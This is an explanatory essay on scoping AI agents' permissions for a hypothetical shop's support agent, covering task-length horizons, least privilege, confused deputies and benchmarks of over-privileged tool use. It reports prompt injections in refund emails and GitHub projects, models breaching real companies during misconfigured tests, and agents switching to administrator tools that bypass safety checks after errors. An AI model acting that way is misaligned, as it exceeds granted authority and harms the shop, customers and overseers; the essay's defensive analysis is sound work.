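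The two horizons are far apart. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at only about 3 hours. The older GPT-5 had a similar gap, with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's report as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). So the length of task a delegator can give an agent depends on how often the agent has to succeed.

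Few shops would accept 80% for refunds. METR finds its horizons by fitting a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h_{50} - \ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls with length. GPT-5's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. If the curve held all the way down, GPT-5 would reach 95% only on tasks of under 4 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 30 seconds.

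For short tasks, the time a person needs is probably a weaker guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's assumption elsewhere. If the same is true of customer support, the shop would gain little by separating five-minute messages from twenty-minute ones, and most of its messages probably fall within that 2 to 30 minute range. A dispute that takes a person half a day is a better candidate for its own class.

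Newer models have much longer horizons. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But in OpenAI's figures from the same autumn, its agents completed only 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data from OpenAI and Google that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real work.

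The comparison isn't exact, because METR and OpenAI used different tasks and may have counted success differently. Still, one would expect some gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work: they were scored automatically, involved no other agents and rarely penalized mistakes.

The horizons also depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised its pool of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models hadn't changed (METR, 2026). The estimates are also very uncertain for models near the limit of what the tasks can measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. A shop can reasonably use length to divide tasks that are otherwise alike, but it shouldn't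 use a chart of software tasks to estimate an agent's success rate on four-hour disputes.

### Three refunds that are hard to classify

A €20 refund and a €2,000 refund belong in one class if the agent applies the same policy with the same tool, because the amount then changes only the cost of a mistake. The shop should demand a higher success rate for the larger one. But expensive orders attract more fraud, and they may contain more items or come with a separate warranty. If nearly all the refunds in the log are small, the shop has no direct evidence on whether these differences affect the agent's success rate. It should therefore have staff check the first few dozen large refunds, and split the class if the agent does noticeably worse on them.

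Success with refund requests in English is good evidence that the agent can apply the policy and use the refund tool, but weaker evidence that it will understand a complaint in Polish. The shop can test this with little effort by translating refund requests it has already settled and giving the agent both versions. If the results differ, the language is probably the cause, since nothing else changed. Translated messages tend to be tidier than what customers write themselves, so a good result is a reason to merge the English and Polish classes provisionally and keep checking the Polish refunds.

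The hardest case is a refund email that contains a prompt injection, such as a line telling the agent to refund every order on the account. Handling it requires the same policy and tool as any other refund, so most of the features above would put it in the same class. It still fails the test, because a thousand correct refunds for honest customers are almost no evidence that the agent will ignore a planted instruction, even though they are evidence that it can apply the policy. An attacker can also reword an injection that fails, so there may be no stable success rate to estimate.

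The shop often won't recognise an email with planted instructions until the agent has read it, so it can't simply put such emails in their own class and send them to staff. It can instead measure separately how well the agent resists planted instructions. Staff can insert instructions into copies of old emails and count how often the agent follows them, though the result only covers the wordings that staff thought of.

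## The minimum permissions a task needs

Even an agent that resists planted instructions well will probably follow one eventually, and the damage will depend on what the agent can do. Least privilege limits that damage by granting the agent only the permissions its task needs. To apply it, the shop has to define "needs" precisely enough to check a list of permissions against the definition.

### Sufficient and minimal sets

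A set of permissions is *sufficient* for a task if the agent can complete the task with it. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one permission makes the task impossible. For a refund, the permissions to look up the order and to refund it form a minimal set. If the shop adds permission to delete accounts, the set is still sufficient but no longer minimal.

This definition goes wrong when a single permission covers a lot. If the shop grants only "full access to the payments system", the set has one member that the shop can't remove, so it counts as minimal. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, avoids this by comparing sets by the operations they allow. If $M(s)$ is the set of operations that permission $s$ allows, a set of permissions $F$ allows

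$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

For a task made up of operations $T$, a set of permissions $F$ is sufficient if $T \subseteq A(F)$, where $A(F)$ is the set of operations that $F$ allows. A sufficient set $F$ is minimal if no other available sufficient set allows only part of $A(F)$. Under this definition, full access is no longer minimal once the payments system offers a separate permission for refunds.

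A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions. The agent might find an order by its number or by searching for the customer's email address, and each method needs a permission that the other doesn't. Software companies also sell permissions in bundles, so two bundles can both cover a task while each allows extra operations that the other doesn't. There would be exactly one minimal set if the agent could do the task in only one way and the shop could permit each operation separately.

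Xu measured how often bundled permissions alone leave a task with no unique minimum, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each permission allows. This happened for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which other software reaches a company's Microsoft email, files and user directory, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations, so the rates reflect the permission tables more than the work real agents do.

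One of these tasks was to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two permissions is sufficient for it. The "bigquery" permission allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The "cloud-platform.read-only" permission allows 565, and Xu counted 61 of those as changing something, despite the permission's name. Neither set of operations contains the other, so neither permission is more minimal under the definition.

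A delegator choosing between the two permissions has to decide how much worse a change is than a read. If a read counts as 1 unit of possible harm and a change as $w$, the total is $142 + 144w$ for "bigquery" and $504 + 61w$ for the read-only permission. The totals are equal when $w$ is about 4.4, so a delegator should choose the read-only permission if they think $w$ is higher, and "bigquery" otherwise. Treating all reads alike is crude, since reading the payroll does more harm than reading a project's name, but any choice between the two permissions involves weighing reads against changes.

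Vendors' risk ratings aren't enough to choose between permissions. For one task, Microsoft gives its highest risk level, 4, both to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which software requests an operation) and to one that reaches 11. The agent can't be relied on to choose well either. Xu had six leading models choose from mixed lists of permissions, and they picked a minimal option 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. A delegator can rule out the worse option in these cases without deciding how much each measure matters. Xu recommends showing the remaining options to whoever approves the grant.

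Weights can also be used to choose between routes to the same goal. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives a read-only tool a weight of 0 and a tool that makes reversible changes a weight of 1. A tool gets a 4 if it moves money or if its effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders. A route's score is its number of steps plus $\lambda$ times the sum of its weights, and the route with the lowest score is chosen. The delegator sets $\lambda$ higher the more it cares about avoiding harm.

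Suppose a customer has opened two accounts by mistake and wants to keep one. The agent could look up the accounts and delete the spare, which scores $2 + 4\lambda$ (lower is better). Or it could look them up, move the orders across and deactivate the spare, which scores $3 + 2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent deletes the account because that is quicker. Above 0.5, it takes the longer route, which scores 7 against 10 at Iyer and Babu's default of 2. The shop can then leave the deletion tool disconnected. The weight of 4 is a convention, as Iyer and Babu acknowledge, but it needs to make one high-risk step count for more than two medium ones.

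### How to narrow a permission

An agent with the right tools can still have far too much permission, because a tool can do more than any one task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether it may call a tool at the current step, which inputs it may use, how much data comes back, and what it may pass on to a sub-agent (another agent that does part of the task).

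Iyer and Babu regard every visible tool as temporary authority. An agent summarising an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. If it can see those tools while reading an attacker's email, the delegator is relying on the model to refuse the attacker's instructions. The model can't use those tools, whatever it reads, if the software hides them and rejects any call to a hidden tool. Hiding tools doesn't prevent mistakes with the tools that the task does need, so an agent with a refund tool can still enter the wrong order number.

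The shop's software can also restrict permissions at each step, for example by blocking the refund tool until it has confirmed who the customer is. The confirmation has to come from a source that an attacker can't write to. Iyer and Babu's defence collapsed when they let planted text set the facts that unlock a tool, such as "recipient confirmed". The shop should therefore rely on its login system and ignore any claim about identity in the message.

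The shop can restrict the tool's inputs to a specific order, amount and card. It can also restrict the data the agent sees, so that the look-up tool returns the delivery status without the customer's address. The shop can also limit how long a permission lasts and how much or how often the agent may use it. An expiry time isn't enough on its own, because the agent may finish the task, or the customer may withdraw the request, before the permission expires. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be proper as the first step of a task but improper as the fiftieth.

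### From the payments system to one refund

Suppose a customer reports that a €38 vase arrived broken. The shop's payments system can charge cards, issue refunds, list past payments and change the bank account that receives the shop's income. Starting from full access, the shop can narrow the agent's permission one limit at a time:

| Limit | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Only the refund tool | Charge cards, list payments or change the shop's bank account |
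| Only after the software confirms the customer's identity | Issue a refund in reply to an anonymous message |
| Only this order | Refund other orders because of a planted instruction |
| Only to the original card | Send money to an attacker's card |
| Up to the order's price | Pay out more than €38 in one refund |
| One refund | Pay out €38 again and again |
| Within ten minutes | Use leftover permission while handling a later message |
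| Only a success or failure notice comes back | Repeat card details in its reply |
| No passing on | Let a sub-agent issue the refund |

The resulting permission allows one refund for this order, to the original card, up to the order's price, within ten minutes. The shop can lose at most €38 through it, and only to the card that paid for the vase. These limits only work if the shop's software fills in the order and the card, because a planted instruction can change those details if the agent fills them in.

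The agent can still refund a customer who dropped the vase. Limits on its permissions can't block undeserved refunds while allowing deserved ones, because both are the same operation with the same inputs. The shop depends on the agent's competence to tell them apart.

A permission can also be too narrow. If the shop fixed the amount at exactly €38, the agent couldn't offer half the price for a small chip. And if the original card has expired, even the permission above may not be enough, and somebody will have to approve another way to pay.

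Nobody could write such a permission by hand for every message. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for giving staff permissions by role because they couldn't reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work, though it makes mistakes.

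### The confused deputy

The limit to "this order" protects against an old problem in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to any file there. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote its output over the billing records.

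A *confused deputy* is a program that someone induces to misuse its valid authority. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to tell the system which one it was using for a particular file. A list of forbidden file names would have been a poor fix, because someone would have had to update it whenever the company added a sensitive file. Hardy's solution was a capability, which in security engineering means an unforgeable ticket. The customer includes a ticket for the output file with the request, and the compiler uses that ticket to write the output. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no ticket for that file to give the compiler.

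A support agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts for a customer but uses the shop's authority over everybody's orders. If someone persuades it in a message to refund somebody else's order, the payments system receives a valid request from the shop's own agent. A permission that covers only this customer's order prevents that refund, just as Hardy's ticket prevents the compiler's mistake.

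Sub-agents make the problem worse. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The sub-agent then pays with a valid credential. The payment service can check who is calling, but it has no way to trace the request to a stranger's email.

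The remedy is *privilege attenuation*, in which an agent gives a sub-agent only a subset of its own permissions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend limiting that subset to what the sub-task strictly requires, and possibly adding rules about which permissions an agent may pass on at all. An agent that can only read invoices then cannot give a sub-agent authority to pay them. But attenuation fails if the finance sub-agent also has its own payment credential, as in the invoice example, so the sub-agent must use only the permissions it receives. Similarly, if an agent may refund up to €38 and gives each of three sub-agents the same cap, they could refund €114 in total unless the software counts their refunds together.

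### Hard cases for the definition

Often nobody knows a task's steps in advance. An agent looking into a missing parcel may discover that the warehouse split the order in two, and then it needs the second tracking record. The shop can't know at the start which permissions the agent will need, but it can grant the narrowest sufficient permission at each step. This usually seems to produce the smallest set of permissions that the whole task needs. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services, and it did so in at least 98.8% of them. Each workflow stayed within one Google service, and Google's permissions are unusually fine-grained, so the approach may work less well elsewhere.

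Some requests are ambiguous. "Please close my account" could mean deleting the account or cancelling a subscription, and the two tasks need different minimum permissions. Granting everything that either reading might need would give the agent the deletion tool even though the customer may only want to cancel a subscription. It is safer to grant only what both readings share, which is permission to view the account, and have the agent ask the customer which they meant. Christodorescu and colleagues warn against having software resolve the ambiguity using everything else the agent has read, because some of that text may come from an attacker.

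A command line, where the agent types instructions to the computer, is a single tool that grants hundreds of permissions. Access tokens, which software presents in place of a password, can be just as broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. An older type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. The definition covers tools and tokens this broad if the delegator counts operations instead of tools. The delegator can reduce the number of operations by replacing the command line with a few narrow tools, or by running it on an isolated machine that contains only the files for the task.

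The delegator also has to state the limits in terms that relate to the task. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. A rule about clicks is useless, because the same click can open a page or delete an account. They point to a system that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the two actions look different.

The definition is least useful when two permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read private files and post publicly can leak what it reads, which neither permission would allow alone. Parkinson and colleagues cite an attack on GitHub users in which an instruction planted in a public project could make an agent read its user's private projects and publish what it found. They adopt a rule, published by Meta in 2025, that forbids an agent from combining three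 things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate outside.

A minimal set of permissions can still break this rule and be unsafe. To do its job, the support agent must read strangers' messages, look up private orders and send replies. The shop can narrow these permissions until the combination is harmless. If the look-up tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and replies go only to that customer, a planted instruction can reveal little that the customer couldn't already see.

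Splitting the work between agents doesn't necessarily help. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that one agent may be unable to read sensitive data but able to approve another agent's access to it. Similarly, a shop's agent with no refund tool might mark claims as "approved" in a file that a second agent reads before issuing refunds. Staff who review each agent's permissions separately will probably see nothing wrong. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, through shared files or messages, and reviewing their combined permissions.

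### Intended and effective permission

The *intended permission* is what the delegator means to grant. The *effective permission* is everything the agent can actually cause to happen, including through credentials stored inside its tools. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured cybersecurity tests had left its models with open internet access, which they used to break into the systems of three real organisations (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026).

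Even a much smaller system can give an agent more access than its list of tools shows. The shop's look-up tool might connect to the customer database with an administrator's password. This is harmless if the tool accepts only an order number, but if it accepts any database command, the agent can delete accounts without a deletion tool. The shop should test the limits directly, for example by sending a deletion command through the look-up tool to a copy of the database.

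### Permissions that widen on request

Agents are attractive mainly because they find their own way to a goal. One might object that if the shop has to list every operation in advance, it could write an ordinary program to carry them out and avoid paying for an agent. A strict minimum is also based on the route the shop had in mind, and the agent may find a better one.

This is a good objection to permissions that stay fixed for the whole task. But an agent can start with very few permissions, ask for more when it needs them, and still be free to choose its route. Parkinson and colleagues propose a detailed version in which the agent always holds a small *baseline* of permissions. It can obtain more without asking a person, within an *envelope* that its owner sets. A *ceiling* rules out certain combinations entirely, such as Meta's three. Extra permissions expire after a fixed time, and the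 more powerful ones expire sooner. For example, a read permission might last 60 minutes and a write permission 20.

Each extra permission also costs the agent points from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\varphi} \sum_g h_g w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the power of permission $g$ (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration) and $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. $\varphi$ is the share of the nearest forbidden combination that the session already contains. With one of Meta's three elements present, costs rise by half, and with two they triple. The software refuses the third at any price. An element counts until the session ends, even if the permission behind it has expired, because the agent still has what it read.

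In one worked example, an agent has to repair a public software project. It spends six minutes reading the code at 1.5 points a minute, adds write permission for another six at 14 points a minute, and then gives both permissions back, for a total of 93 points. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have come to 240 points. The agent sees these rates before it acts, so it can consider them when choosing an approach.

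The support agent's baseline could be permission to look up the current customer's orders, and its envelope could include the single refund described above. Anything else, such as sending the refund to a different card because the original has expired, would go to staff. The baseline can be generous for low-stakes, reversible work, because withholding a harmless look-up would delay the customer without preventing any harm. Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for this kind of work.

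Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the proposal on real agents, and their example is a simulation with illustrative numbers. Models may ignore the prices, or save points by leaving the job half done. An attacker could use up the budget and block legitimate work. The budget also limits how much access the agent holds and for how long, which doesn't help much when a leak takes seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore put irreversible operations under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

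Letting an agent request more permissions also gives an attacker a new target, the person who approves the requests. A hijacked agent can invent a plausible reason for needing more access. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the software, rather than the agent, to write the explanation from facts it has recorded itself, such as the task and the permissions requested, and to combine repeated requests into one. In their simulated attack, the owner sees a single request for access to 22 private projects from an agent whose task is to summarise the issues in a public project.

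## Setting permissions in practice, and how often it goes wrong

Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents use the least powerful tool that does the job. Many used more powerful tools than the task needed, mostly after another tool had failed. The shop therefore can't avoid the work of narrowing permissions by connecting every tool and relying on the agent to choose. A delegator has to set limits outside the agent, and the methods for doing that sometimes grant too much or too little access.

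### Whether agents limit themselves

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents use a needlessly powerful tool. Each of its 544 scenarios has a request and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are standard, and the other three have extra power, for example because they skip a validation step or act with an administrator's rights. Two language models checked from the tools' descriptions that every tool could complete the task, and human reviewers then removed scenarios where a standard tool couldn't do the job.

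The tools are simulated, and an agent gets up to five turns. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three standard ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

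The rates also varied by subject. DeepSeek-v3.2 used a needlessly powerful tool in 46.4% of infrastructure scenarios and 25.4% of coding ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents repairing servers treat powerful operations as a normal response to a fault. But each subject has only 56 to 83 scenarios, so chance could explain much of the gap. The kind of extra power made a bigger difference. Qwen3-8B chose tools that bypass a safety check in 87.1% of the scenarios that offered them, but tools that affect more people or systems than necessary in only 37.4%. Ten of the eleven models had a higher rate for tools that bypass a safety check. If the shop's agent behaves similarly, it is more likely to use a refund tool that skips the fraud check than one that refunds a whole batch of orders.

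### What happens after a tool fails

GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In another case, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. When the normal enrolment tool returned an error with a request to try again, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that overrode all the enrolment rules.

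Every ToolPrivBench scenario included tool failures, so these counts can't show what the agents would have done without them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the scenarios with and without failures on three small models. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. When the standard tools failed at first, it used one too early in 56.6%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9% either way, partly because it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

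A shop that tests its agent only while all its systems are working would therefore miss most of this behaviour. It should also make the refund tool fail on purpose in a test copy of its systems and see what the agent tries next.

The benchmark's scoring rule is lenient in one respect. It doesn't count a failure when an agent tries each of the three standard tools once, gets a temporary error each time and then uses a powerful tool, even though a second call to any of the three would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use of a powerful tool, the rate for Kimi K2.5 rose from 18.0% to 87.3%. Although giving up on a tool after an error is often sensible, the benchmark's errors were clearly temporary, and in a real system the agent could have waited or told the user about the problem.

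A low rate of powerful-tool use can also mean that an agent gives up easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool at some point in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of them. It usually tried each standard tool once and then reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. A shop would want this behavior when the task is to delete an account, but would prefer that the agent try again when a customer only wants to know where a parcel is.

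### Instructions, labels and training

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to use the least powerful tool and to retry a failed tool before moving to a stronger one. Parkinson and colleagues tested this instruction. They also tested ending each tool's description with a label that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. A standard tool might be labelled "write, cost 3/10" and an administrator's tool "administer, cost 8/10".

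Labels alone had the biggest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, whose rate of using a powerful tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of this improvement was only a delay, because the agent still used a powerful tool after trying all three standard ones. The share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%.

Labels and the instruction together worked better:

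| Model | Used a powerful tool at any point: no help → both | Completed the task with standard tools only: no help → both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone led to more tasks completed with standard tools than the instruction and labels together.

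The content of the labels mattered. Labels that used the same format but gave each tool's typical response time didn't reduce early use of powerful tools on any model, and increased it by 12.1 points on DeepSeek-v3.2. On two small models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the costs were random, so the labels needn't be perfect. The results also suggest a model will follow a wrong label, and an attacker who can edit a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a low cost. The shop should write the labels itself rather than accept them from the tool's supplier.

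Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it didn't work well against needlessly powerful tool use. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of needlessly powerful tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful tasks hadn't taught the agent to do permitted tasks with less powerful tools.

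Training aimed at tool choice worked better. Yang and colleagues rewarded a model with 1 for finishing with standard tools only, 0.3 for trying all the standard tools before a powerful one, and −1 for using a powerful tool sooner, with small adjustments for length. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. But in training, as in the benchmark, standard tools failed on the first call and worked on the second. The model may partly have learned to call every tool twice, which would help less with tools that fail in other ways.

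Neither study tested newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Parkinson and colleagues used to draft their labels, and these may well do better. The results also depend on the set-up. On the same scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. A delegator who wants to rely on an agent's restraint would have to measure it in the exact configuration they plan to use. Disconnecting the powerful tool is easier and works regardless of what the model does.

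### Counting over-grants and under-grants

An *over-grant* is a permission that the agent receives but the task doesn't need, and an *under-grant* is one that the task needs but the agent doesn't receive. If a task needs the set of permissions $N$ and the agent receives the set $G$, the over-grants are $G \setminus N$ and the under-grants are $N \setminus G$. Somebody has to write down $N$ for a sample of tasks before the delegator can count either kind of error.

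Because some permissions are more dangerous than others, it helps to give each one a weight. The total weight of a set is then its *exposure*, and a method for setting permissions can be scored by how much exposure it removes compared with granting everything. If $A$ is the set of all permissions and $w$ is the total weight of a set, the exposure removed is

$$w(A) - w(G) = \big[w(A \setminus N) - w(G \setminus N)\big] + w(N \setminus G)$$

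The part in brackets is the unneeded exposure that the method removed. The last term is the needed exposure it removed by mistake, and this term counts in the method's favour.

Suppose the shop gives look-ups a weight of 1, refunds 2 and deletions 3. Of 100 messages, 90 need only a look-up, 9 need a look-up and a refund, and 1 needs a look-up and a deletion. Four ways of granting permissions would score as follows:

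| Permissions granted for each message | Exposure removed | Messages with an over-grant | Messages with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Look-up and refund | 50% | 91 | 1 |
| Exactly what the message needs | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Look-up only | 83% | 0 | 10 |

Granting an agent only look-up permissions removes more exposure than granting exactly what each task needs, because the agent can then never issue refunds or delete accounts, even for tasks that require it. Granting no permissions would remove 100% of the exposure. A figure for removed exposure is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the share of tasks in which the agent lacked a permission it needed.

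Too little access is also easier to notice than too much, because the agent soon leaves a task unfinished or asks for help. Excess access may go unnoticed for years, until the agent makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction. Complaints will therefore push the shop towards granting more access unless somebody checks for permissions the agent doesn't need.

### Rules written by hand

In the traditional method, someone defines roles and lists the permissions for each. Microsoft recommended in July 2026 that companies base an agent's roles on the smallest meaningful tasks, such as "create a draft ticket", rather than on teams or departments. The shop might define one role for answering questions about orders, another for refunds, and a third for closing accounts, and run the agent in the first role by default.

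Rules like these are predictable, and a customer can't change them by writing a clever message. The shop can also add a second limit that holds even if somebody edits a role carelessly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls this a permission boundary. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* advises putting one on every agent's role, so that an agent able to edit access rules can't give itself more power.

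But hand-written roles tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick and the job seems harmless. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds permission to make changes, usually more than the job requires, and nobody redesigns the role. AWS warns about a similar pattern, in which staff respond to each access error by granting more permissions and never remove any.

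The available figures suggest that the excess in permissions is large. In their proposal for permissions that widen on request, Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud systems in which users and programs had used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. The 1% figure overstates the problem somewhat, since an unused permission may still be needed, for example to restore a backup after a fire.

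### Permissions predicted from the task

A role has to cover everything its holder might do, so it is too broad for almost any single task. Software can set narrower permissions by reading the task and predicting which ones it needs. The independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan measured the improvement over roles in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*.

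Noyan used 600 tasks for an imaginary company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it required, out of 15. Four permissions had a weight of 3, eight had a weight of 2 and three had a weight of 1. An agent's exposure was the sum of the weights of its permissions, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run on its own computers, as a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

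For each permission, the classifier estimates the probability that the task needs it, and the software grants the permission if the probability is above a threshold. The thresholds were 0.8 for the most dangerous permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the least dangerous. A threshold reflects a judgement about the cost of each error. If an over-grant costs $c_o$, an under-grant costs $c_u$ and the estimated probability $p$ is accurate, then granting is the better choice when $p\,c_u > (1-p)\,c_o$, or

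$$p > \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_u}$$

A threshold of 0.8 therefore makes sense if an over-grant is four times as bad as an under-grant, and a threshold of 0.4 if it is two-thirds as bad.

The results on the 100 test tasks were:

| Method | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits by department | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Role limits left an average exposure of about 22 out of 31, compared with about 5 for the classifier. This is strong evidence that most of the excess in these roles came from ignoring the task. The classifier's over-grants were small, averaging a weight of 0.53 per task.

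The last row shows that removed exposure can rise when a system gets worse. Adding the role limits to the classifier raised the figure by 0.2 points, but the whole increase came from two tasks where the role limits took away a permission the task needed.

The classifier also left little room for improvement. Average exposure under it was 4.89, of which 0.53 was excess, so the tasks needed at least 4.36. The 21 tasks with under-grants each needed at least one more point of exposure. Even a perfect method could therefore have removed no more than about 85% of the exposure. A method that removed 95% in the same tasks would be withholding permissions they needed.

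Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for deciding whether a company could rely on the system to enforce permissions. Fewer than 10% of tasks should have an under-grant, and average precision should be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of grants that the task needed, here averaged over the 15 permissions. No version met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the 95% interval for the 21% under-grant rate runs from about 14% to 30%, so even its low end is above the 10% limit.

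A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not solve the problem. In a direct comparison at slightly looser thresholds, it withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier, but granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23%. A company could choose between the two by weighing interrupted work against the extra exposure from unneeded permissions.

Better-defined permissions might help more than a better model. The permission to read the company database accounted for 25% of the classifier's over-grants because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. In another test, Noyan replaced the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed rule, and under-grants fell from 21% to 18% of tasks while precision rose. The shop could split "read customer records" into separate permissions for order status and payment details before it trains a model.

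Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. The rules made no difference when the classifier set permissions, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan bypassed the classifier and applied the rules to the broad role limits, the rules blocked 31% of legitimate tasks in the data department. All departments could read uploaded files, so the rule removed web access even from tasks that didn't involve a file. Across the company, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks didn't need both permissions. A rule that applies only when the agent tries to use the second permission should avoid nearly all of these errors, but Noyan didn't test one.

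The test tasks came from the same six departments as the training tasks, and none were deceptive. This is a serious limitation for a customer-support agent, because an employee usually writes the task in Noyan's setting, while much of the text in the shop comes from strangers. A classifier may correctly predict that "please delete the account of my ex-husband" requires the deletion tool, but it can't determine whether the customer has the right to ask. The shop still has to check that against its own login records.

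### Permissions derived from past access

A company that already has an agent running can check which permissions the agent has used and grant only those. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can draft a policy for this from CloudTrail, a log of requests to AWS services. The company chooses a role and a period of up to 90 days. For some services the draft lists the individual operations, and for others the user has to fill them in, according to AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity*. Someone then reviews the draft and replaces the old policy with it. In one of AWS's examples, a developer tests an application for 15 days and generates its permissions from that activity.

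This takes little effort, needs no labelled tasks, and is a good way to find permissions that nobody has used. But the log records what the agent did, which can be more or less than its tasks required.

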